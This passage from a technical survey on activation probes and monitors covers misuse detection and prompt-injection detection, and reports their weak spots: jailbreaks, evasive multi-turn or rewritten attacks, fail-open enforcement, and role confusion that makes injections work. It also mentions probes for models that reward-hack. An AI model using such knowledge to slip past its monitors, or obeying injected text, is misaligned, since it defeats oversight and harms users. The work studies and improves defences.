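Red-teaming under a bounty programme also misses some attacks. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across most of the target questions) for the cascade with two text classifiers.

### How many refusals are mistakes?

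At the rates from the shadow deployment, the probe would send 55,000 of every million exchanges (5.5%) to the second classifier, and the system would refuse 500 (0.05%). The other 54,500 escalated exchanges would continue, and their users would have no reason to know that a second model had read them.

How many of the 500 are attacks depends on how common attacks are, so this part needs an assumption. Say that one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, which makes ten in the million, and that the system catches nine of them. Then 491 of the 500 refusals, or 98%, hit somebody harmless. In general, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

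$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are attacks, $r$ is the share of attacks that the system catches, and $f$ is its false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless $f$ is tiny as well. The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate, as the table below illustrates. It keeps the 500 refusals and the 90% catch rate fixed.

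| Assumed rate of attacks | Attacks in a million exchanges | Caught | Harmless exchanges refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

For half of the refusals to be correct, about one exchange in 3,600 would have to be an attack. That rate seems far too high for attempts to use a general-purpose chatbot to help build weapons of mass destruction, though it might be realistic for milder kinds of misuse. A better catch rate would hardly help, since catching all ten attacks in the first row would only reduce the mistaken refusals from 491 to 490.

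The system wrongly refuses about one harmless exchange in 2,000, and a company may well accept that to stop nine attempts to build a weapon. But a single refusal is poor evidence against the person who received it, and a company that closed accounts after one alarm would mostly close innocent people's accounts. Repeated alarms from one account are better evidence, although a toxicologist may set off the same false alarm every working day.

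This arithmetic is also why the probe needs a second stage. If the service blocked everything the probe escalates, it would stop about 6,100 exchanges for every attack it caught. A probe alone would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more attacks. The cascade still misses any attack that the probe fails to escalate, because the second stage never checks it.

### A short request in a very long prompt

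Gemini, Google's family of language models, accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that ordinary probes for detecting cyberattack requests failed on such prompts. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the user's input. The researchers trained nearly all of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones that contained a harmful request among large amounts of code.

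The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request in a long prompt barely changes the average. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 form a harmful request and score 10, while the rest score −2. The average is −1.9987, compared with −2 without the request, and no usable threshold can separate the two. In the test, this probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

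An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns how much each token should count. It still missed 88%. An alternative is to take the highest score anywhere in the prompt. MultiMax does this for several separately learned scores and adds up the maximums. It missed almost nothing, but it flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for a falsely high score.

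The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $w$ is the width of the window, $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. Averaging limits the effect of a single stray token, much as Anthropic's smoothing does, and taking the maximum keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a short request. Small neural networks process each activation before this step, so the probe isn't linear.

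| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Windowed probe (the chosen design) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
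| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The second row resembles an older Anthropic design but does not use the 2026 system's training method, so it does not test that system. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models write programs and improve them over many rounds. Starting from an attention probe, it produced a design about as good as the researchers' own.

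An ordinary attention probe can learn to handle long inputs if the training data contain them, but this made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory and had to be moved in and out. For a company that retrains its probes with every new model, a design that works on long inputs after training only on short ones is worth a slightly higher error.

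Because attacks are rare, the weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. It also counts it 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity, such as how a famous break-in worked. By this measure, the chosen probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and it beats the smaller Flash-Lite, which scored 3.71%. The paper states in one place that a variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but its figures give that variant a weighted error of 2.50%, a higher error than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

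Google's cascade works a little differently from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds, and the probe can decide by itself at both ends:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < \text{score} < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if the probe's score} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Nearly all of the cost comes from the uncertain cases in the middle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is reliable, but the improvement in accuracy may not be, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings the researchers compared.

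The chosen probe is still weak against deliberately evasive attacks. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Google has still deployed probes based on these findings in Gemini, which is reasonable if most people who misuse a model make little effort to avoid detection.

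### Finding the harmful part of an agent's work

A monitor for an agent needs to identify which part of a session is harmful, which a chatbot's safeguard mostly doesn't need to do. An agent's session may include an hour of normal programming, one harmful request, a refusal, and then more normal programming. A monitor that can only classify the whole session as harmful is little help to a service that wants to stop one action and let the rest continue.

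Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tackle this with a probe for Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. For each token, the probe compresses one layer's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses them to update a running state $u_t$ of 128 numbers. It then computes the harm score from this state. The update has the form

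$$u_t = (1-g_t)\odot u_{t-1} + g_t \odot c_t$$

where $c_t$ is a proposed new state, $g_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. This is the exponential moving average again, except that the probe computes the mixing proportions afresh for every token. It can learn to hold on to the fact that a user mentioned a stolen password, and to let an irrelevant file listing pass.

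The training labels are also finer. A language model divided each recorded session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Further calls to a language model answered a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy for each chunk. If the answers were uncertain and could lead to different verdicts, the chunk got no label. This produced over a million labelled chunks. In a matched comparison, probes trained on these labels were much better at locating harmful requests than probes trained with one label per session, but slightly worse at telling which sessions contained any harm.

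The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test sessions, while the best of three text monitors caught 72.7%. That monitor, the open-weight model Kimi K3, read each chunk along with the text before it. The researchers had set each detector's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. How the probe and the monitor compare depends on what is counted.

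| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harmful content caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Partial AUROC, chunks | 0.884 | 0.781 |
| Partial AUROC, sessions | 0.950 | 0.910 |

The probe also flags more harmless chunks, so part of its lead at this setting comes from raising more alarms. Partial AUROC corrects for this by considering only thresholds with a false positive rate below 10%. It uses the same scale as ordinary AUROC, and the probe is still clearly ahead on chunks. On whole sessions, the two methods are close at the setting above. With stricter thresholds, aimed at flagging 1% of harmless sessions, the probe catches 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 64.9% for the other method.

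There are two reasons to discount the probe's lead over Kimi K3 somewhat. First, the probe was trained on a million labels from the same procedure that labelled the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. A text classifier trained on the same labels might close much of the gap. Second, the test leaves out chunks that the labelling procedure could not settle, which are presumably the hard cases. However, some of the probe's false alarms may be labelling errors. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions, and when the researchers read some of the former, many looked harmful to them.

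An alarm's timing matters if the aim is to intervene. In 56% of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe's first alarm came during the first harmful chunk. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and the probe raised no alarm in the other 6%. A late alarm is still useful in a conversation, but much less so if an agent has already erased a database.

### Where text monitors still do better

Reading activations isn't the better choice for every kind of traffic. Alfano and colleagues ran their detectors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. The probe flagged 18 of them (0.56%), while Kimi K3, a text monitor, flagged one. The comparison isn't exact, because the text monitors read whole sessions and had their own thresholds, but the difference is big enough to matter. At these rates, a million harmless sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms from the probe and 300 from Kimi K3.

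The text monitors also did slightly better on isolated requests. The test used 1,000 harmful requests for help with known attack techniques and 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. All three text monitors had a higher partial AUROC (0.877 to 0.893) than the probe (0.867). At the 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, nearly twice Kimi K3's 2.9%. The probe was trained on long agentic sessions, and a single question gives its running state little to accumulate. Training data more like these requests might help.

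In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe detected most of the successful jailbreaks. The security company Gray Swan had used an automated attacker against Beam, and 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. Only 0.56% of the attempts both succeeded and would have escaped the probe. The attacker had succeeded at least once on 77 of its 88 goals, and for 16 goals at least one success would have gone undetected. However, the attacker had never encountered the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to it.

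### From arithmetic to a running service

The estimate of 20,000 times less computation doesn't include the work of sending activations to the probe and returning scores before the user sees a token. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with Beam running on four processors and 64 people using it at once. When the probe shared one of the four, the service produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. Both setups add little overhead compared with running a second large model that reads everything.

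Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published an account in October 2026 of monitors for cyber misuse that it had trained on Kimi K3. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire described how it built the monitors into the software that serves the model but did not release that integration openly, which makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat. A month earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing the task. The company reported that the probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and that they worked well on data outside their training set. Both accounts are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the second concerns cheating by models, so it is at best indirect evidence about detecting misuse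 by people.

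## From an internal signal to an enforced rule

A probe only produces a score. The software that serves the model has to act on that score to block a request, usually while the same processors handle dozens of other people's requests. Even if a probe detects requests for hacking instructions perfectly, a user can still receive the instructions if the software looks up another user's score, if an optimisation skips the step that reads the activations, or if the software sends the text before the score is ready.

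Zhang and colleagues argue that these problems are the same for every detector, so developers should solve them once rather than separately for each. Their framework, Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), does this inside vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

### The model in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may open which files. By 2001 many projects offered competing ways to tighten this control in Linux. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, noted that such mechanisms had not gained acceptance in mainstream operating systems. According to *Linux Security Module Framework*, the US National Security Agency presented its SELinux project at a meeting of kernel developers in 2001. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, seemed to accept the need for a general framework but preferred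 the security models themselves to be modules that anyone could load.

In the design that followed, the kernel pauses just before an operation such as giving a program access to a file, and passes the details to whichever module the administrator has installed. The module decides whether to allow the operation, and the kernel enforces that decision. An administrator can change the module without changing the enforcement code.

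LMSM divides the work in the same way. A detector, which may be a probe or a few features of a sparse autoencoder, turns each request's activations into named scores. The operator's policy lists which scores to check, when to check them and what to do about the result. Its rules can only refuse a request or stop an answer, so a new rule can never cancel an old one. The shared code between the detector and the policy does everything else and works the same way with any detector.

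The analogy fails in an important respect because a program has to pass through a kernel check, whereas the check in a serving system observes a computation that would run just as well without it.

### Three duties

Each score has to stay with the request that produced it. Requests constantly take over one another's rows in the shared batch, so LMSM files every score under the request's own identifier and starts each new request with an empty record. To test these two safeguards, Zhang and colleagues removed them and left the detectors and rules unchanged. They sent 852 prompts twice each, under a policy that checks after every token. Of the 1,704 decisions, 904 changed. The service released 878 responses that it would otherwise have refused, all to prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, even though nobody had tried to exploit the batching. With both safeguards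 in place, the researchers found no mix-up in 37,488 requests.

The checks also have to run. Serving software saves time by replaying recorded sequences of operations and reusing earlier results for prompts that begin alike. Either shortcut can bypass the code that reads the activations without causing a crash, so the operator may not notice. LMSM therefore stores the current step number with the activations it captures. If a later check finds an unexpected number, the activations are out of date. Every request ends with one of three recorded outcomes.

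| Outcome | When it applies | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Every observation and check that the policy requires took place | The answer or a refusal, as the rules decide |
| Not reached | The answer ended before a check was due | Whatever the operator chose in advance for this case |
| Execution failed | An observation is missing, or a check that was due did not run | A fixed refusal |

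LMSM therefore does not treat a missing check as permission. When the researchers removed the captured activations of 384 requests and a single observation from each of 32 others, all 416 requests would have received the fixed refusal. LMSM also refused to start in each of eleven unsupported configurations.

The last duty is to hold back text until the checks on it have finished. LMSM's gate holds the whole answer until the model stops writing, so a refusal can replace all of it. Commercial text filters often work on smaller pieces. By default, the guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock service hold each piece of a streamed answer until they have scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can switch to a mode that sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background, but users may then see inappropriate content before the scan finishes.

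### Failing open and failing closed

When a safeguard breaks, it can either let requests through unchecked, which is called failing open, or block them, which is called failing closed. LMSM fails closed whenever a check goes wrong. Microsoft made the opposite choice for the text filter in its Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, so the customer's software has to look for an error message inside it to detect that the content went unfiltered.

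When a monitor fails, it can be reasonable either to block requests (failing closed) or to let them through unchecked (failing open). Blocking them makes the service unavailable. Letting them through keeps the service running, but it gives attackers a reason to overload the monitor.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) is an open-source library for running probes while a model generates text. An inline probe pauses generation until it returns a verdict, and it can stop the request. For each inline probe, the operator can set a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose whether generation continues or stops when the time runs out. Khatri recommends continuing for quality monitors, and stopping for safety checks where unchecked text would be worse than a truncated answer.

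An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and only records what it finds. If it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest activations in the queue, so the check fails open for those activations. In one test, Khatri used a probe that needed about twice as long per activation as the model needed per token. The probe processed 479 of 1,008 activations and missed the rest. When Khatri set the library to wait for the probe instead, the probe missed none, but the model generated text at less than half its normal speed.

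Undercurrent has another safeguard for probes that keep timing out, but it may not work as intended. After five failures in a row, the library logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode. According to the paper, the software in that mode waits for the probe to finish, however long that takes, so a slow probe would delay users even more.

The library is also at an earlier stage than LMSM. Its connection to vLLM is experimental, and a stop takes effect there at least one token late. While one request waits for an inline probe with a time limit, every other request in the batch waits too. The vLLM connection requires running the model without recorded operations, which is slower. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of their own policies that way, the service ran at only 35% to 49% of its normal speed. Khatri measured the library's overhead only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019,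 on a laptop, and makes no claim about overhead on larger hardware. Khatri also warns that "A probe should never be the sole safety control."

### How much harm the rules stop

A system can carry out a policy perfectly and still release harmful answers if the detector misses them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested policy execution and detection separately. For the second test, they used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with fifteen probes and two policies. One policy checks the answer once, after 64 tokens, and the other checks it after every token.

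| Policy | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 39.4% | 43.2% | 0.8% |
| One check after 64 tokens | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| A check after every token | 5.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The researchers fitted the probes on a separate part of WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the rise from 0.8% to 3.1% means about six more were wrongly refused.

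The reduction on HarmBench is large, but its size depends on which classifier judges the answers. The table uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which gives a twelvefold reduction with the single check. HarmBench's own classifier gives a sixfold reduction, from 50.1% of answers rated harmful without enforcement to 8.4% with the single check. On 224 prompts about behaviours that played no part in development, the rate fell from 36.2% to 2.2%, so the result does not seem to come from tuning on the test.

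False refusals are a bigger obstacle to wide use. The single-check policy intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests, nearly all of them open-ended. A million such requests would lead to 22,000 interventions at that rate, compared with 500 at the rate Anthropic measured for its cascade. Anthropic's system covers a much narrower range of harms and has a second stage, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but few commercial services would accept the higher one.

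Llama Guard can also filter finished answers. According to a third classifier, harmful answers to HarmBench prompts got through 3.3% of the time with this filter, 1.7% with the single-check policy and 0.5% with both. On harmless XSTest prompts, the false refusal rate was 1.1% with the filter, 3.1% with the single-check policy and 3.3% with both. The small increase over the single-check policy is a good argument for combining them where the operator can accept the extra time.

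With vLLM's usual optimisations on, the service kept at least 96% of its normal throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time. Throughput doesn't measure how long a user waits to see anything, however. The gate holds the complete answer, so users accustomed to watching text appear would see nothing until the end. Zhang and colleagues say that a gate could release each token as soon as its checks finish, although a later refusal could not take back what the user had already read. The current version also cannot split a model across several processors, as operators of the largest models must.

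All of these results cover only single questions, without multi-turn conversations or tool outputs, and attackers who have not adapted to the detector. Running several detectors together might make adaptive attacks harder, but the researchers say nobody yet knows whether it does.

### Rules that people can read and share

When LMSM refuses a request, it records which rule was responsible. This is most useful if a person can understand the rule. One rule that Zhang and colleagues tested uses a few features that respond to cybercrime, taken from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. On its own, this rule cut the rate of harmful answers to HarmBench's cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%, with 2.7% false refusals on XSTest. An operator can switch such a rule on or off without affecting the others.

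Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, want defenders to share rules of this kind, as they have long done with Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malicious files. Their rules combine "cognitive elements", which are simple descriptions of what a model is doing or discussing, such as making a threat or talking about tax. The paper defines 23 elements. Its rule for phishing, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or", is

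$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{tell someone to click} \vee \text{tell someone to provide information} \vee \text{personal information})$$

To detect an element such as threats, the researchers collect a few hundred threatening sentences, have the model rewrite each one while thinking about threats, and train a classifier on the activations. As with other probes, each model needs its own classifier, but another operator can reuse the sentences and rules because they are plain text. The researchers did this for four models with four to eight billion parameters.

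GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories reached 0.97 but flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. These figures probably overstate performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations. GAVEL also flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 8.8% from another. The second rate is far too high for a system that blocks answers automatically. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test blocking, only detection.

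Readable rules make some mistakes easier to find. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda fires when the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics. Anyone reading the rule can see that it would also match a student's essay about an election, which nobody could see from a probe's weights. The team presented the idea at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described it as still a research project. Publishing the rules in an open collection would also let attackers read them.

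*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds even smaller rules from the features of existing sparse autoencoders. A typical rule combines about four features with three or four logical operations. Running a thousand rules at once, some of them artificial, reduced the service's throughput by 2% to 3%. The rules averaged 80.5% accuracy across 24 classification tasks, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes.

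The rules did well on tasks such as spotting spam, where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text. They did worse where the answer depends on how statements relate to each other, and there they trailed a probe that used all 16,384 features of one autoencoder by 5.6 percentage points. That weakness could matter in security, since a phishing email and a bank's genuine notice may contain the same concepts. Spanioli and David have not tried the rules on live traffic. They also warn that the machine-generated descriptions of the features are occasionally wrong, so an operator can read a rule correctly and still misunderstand what it detects.

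## What the inside of a model shows about prompt injection

An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence, so a probe for harmful intent may miss it. A defender who reads activations needs a signal that shows which source the model attributes a text to or whose instructions it is about to follow. Researchers have proposed several such signals since 2024, but some that are good at detecting an injection are poor at showing whether it will work.

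### One stream of tokens

An agent's input includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning and answers, and the web pages, emails and files that tools return. The serving software joins these into a single sequence of tokens, with tags marking the role of each part: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and a model should use a tool's output as information but never obey instructions in it.

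But the tags are also tokens, and the same layers process them and the text they enclose. Nothing in the architecture stops a sentence in an email from affecting the answer the way a user's request would.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) argues that telling the roles apart should still be easy. Modern models mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, so a web page cannot contain a real one. A model would only have to look back to the latest special token and read the role name that follows. A two-layer transformer could do this with something like an induction head. However, training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. In ordinary training conversations, users' messages also sound like users and tool results look like tool results, so a model that judges roles by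 how the text looks makes almost no mistakes. It fails only when someone makes text from one role look like text from another.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that this failure explains why prompt injection works. To measure it, they built role probes, which estimate the role that a model's activations assign to each token. Real conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. Tag and style go together in them, and the probe could learn either one. The researchers instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of the five roles. The five versions contain identical text, so the probe can tell them apart only by what the tags do to the activations. For a token with activation $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

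$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r^\top h_t + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s^\top h_t + b_s}}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the learned weights and constant for that role, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When they removed all the tags, the figure was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. Although the probe had learned only the effect of tags, it responded to the style of the writing, and wrong tags made almost no difference.

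The pattern also held for users' messages from 200 conversations, which the researchers relabelled as tool output in four models.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

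If the tags decided the matter, the third column would be close to zero. They have some effect, but a small one.

Text's position in the prompt also matters, at least for the system role in gpt-oss-20b. The probability of being system text was nearly 100% for untagged text at the very start of a prompt, but only 5% for a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token. This may be why operators' instructions lose authority as they get longer, an effect that earlier researchers had noticed but had no agreed explanation for.

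The most important test for security used an agent asked to summarise web pages. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in every page, changed only the text around it, and measured the command's Userness before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the kind of surrounding text, with each extra 0.1 of Userness multiplying the odds of success by an estimated $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

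This is good evidence that perceived role predicts whether an injection will work, but weaker evidence that it causes the injection to work. The researchers changed the text and not the activations, and some wordings may have raised both Userness and obedience. Steering the activations along the probe's user direction would test this more directly. The agent experiment also used only one fairly small model.

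The paper goes further and concludes that the boundaries between roles dissolve inside the model. Edelman and colleagues found a more mixed picture when they asked models whether a given passage came from a tool. The models relied on both the content of a message and its formatting, in proportions that differed from model to model. Training one model to resist misleading cues of one kind gave it little protection against the other. Current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, can still mistake a tool's output for a user's request.

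Both studies give a reason to distrust high scores on injection benchmarks. A model can refuse a planted command because it has learned to tell who is speaking, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. A benchmark of familiar attacks can't distinguish these explanations, and a model that relies on resemblance has little protection against an attack phrased in a new way.

### What the detectors read

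The simplest detector uses a single activation. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the external text through a model by itself and applies a linear classifier to the residual stream at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole text. The researchers trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an added instruction, and chose the layer that did best on held-out examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections.

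PIShield relies on the idea that data should not contain instructions. That is reasonable for encyclopedia articles, which supplied part of its clean training text, but office email is full of harmless requests. The clean test sets consisted largely of reading passages and questions, so they are a poor guide to how often PIShield would flag a colleague's note asking for a reply by Friday.

Attention Tracker, from Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, reads where the model is looking when it is about to answer. In some attention heads, the last token normally puts much of its weight on the trusted instruction. When the data contain an injection, that weight moves to the injected text, which the paper calls the distraction effect. The stronger a type of attack was, the less attention remained on the original instruction. The detector averages this over a set of heads $H$:

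$$\text{focus} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)}$$

Here $A^{l,h}(I)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the instruction, and $A^{l,h}(D)$ is the attention it gives to the data. The division comes from the published code, while the paper's own formula uses only the attention to the instruction. A head that gives 0.6 to the instruction and 0.2 to the data has a focus of 0.75. If an injection reverses the two numbers, the focus falls to 0.25. The method flags an injection when the average focus is low.

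To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 generated sentences, with and without a very simple injection. They kept a head only if its focus separated the two groups by a wide margin:

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose a head averages 0.70 on clean sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.30 on attacks, with 0.04. It passes, because 0.58 is greater than 0.46. With a standard deviation of 0.08 on attacks, the right-hand side would be 0.62 and the head would fail. No further training is necessary, and the paper reports that the chosen heads work across datasets.

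Attention Tracker detected prompt injection much less reliably in agent tasks than in short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on five small models. Its AUROC averaged 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts but only 0.57, little better than guessing, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. The 0.57 is uncertain because the AgentDojo test had only 51 samples. Long, structured tool outputs seem to cause the drop. On AgentDojo data, about 42% of the attention heads in one of the models attended more to the original instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads.

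A version that gives every head its own weight scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on similar tasks, but between 0.62 and 0.65 after training on other data. Reading attention also takes more memory. Fast serving software does not normally keep the full grid of attention weights, and storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. A detector that kept only the last token's row would need less. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, sponsored the study.

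Perceived role can also be used to detect injections. The serving software can always identify which part of a prompt came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm when the activations there resemble those of a user's message. Ye and colleagues left this use open, and Edelman and colleagues later showed that it works. They trained their probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, with no injections. At false positive rates of up to 1%, these probes detected impersonation better than probes trained on realistic injections. The method detects only attacks that pass for another role. Edelman and colleagues also note that Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

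The last type of detector checks whether the model has just read an injection, whatever it does next. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and recorded tens of thousands of AgentDojo sessions for most of them. They labelled each of a model's turns by whether the latest tool result contained an attack, then trained a linear probe on the activation just before the model starts to write. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions all absent from the training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979.

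These scores are slightly inflated because the best layer was picked using the same test data. The probes may also miss many injections at a strict threshold, as Llorente-Saguer's directions missed many cases of harmful intent despite their AUROC. The breadth of the result is more impressive than the exact scores. A probe trained on English sessions worked in Chinese, and 256 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909. A small model given another model's sessions could also detect injections about as well as a probe on that other model. A company that rents a closed model could therefore run such a detector on its own small open-weight model.

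The probes also kept AUROCs above 0.95 against attacks that another language model had rewritten until they worked against the agent. The rewriting did not target the probes, so this result does not show how well they would detect attacks by someone who can see their scores.

### Five methods on the same attacks

Each of these papers used its own data and its own definition of an attack, so their scores can't be compared directly. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, ran five methods on the same prompts: Attention Tracker, PIShield, role probes, an exposure probe, and a detector based on the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model may go on to use. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, each with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls. Every prompt had a trusted task followed by a clearly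 labelled piece of external content.

The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each attack worked. An attack counted as successful only if the answer visibly complied with the injected instructions. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes. The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same harmless controls.

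| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker is best at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts on both models. PIShield is best on failed attacks. All five methods show the same tendency on both models.

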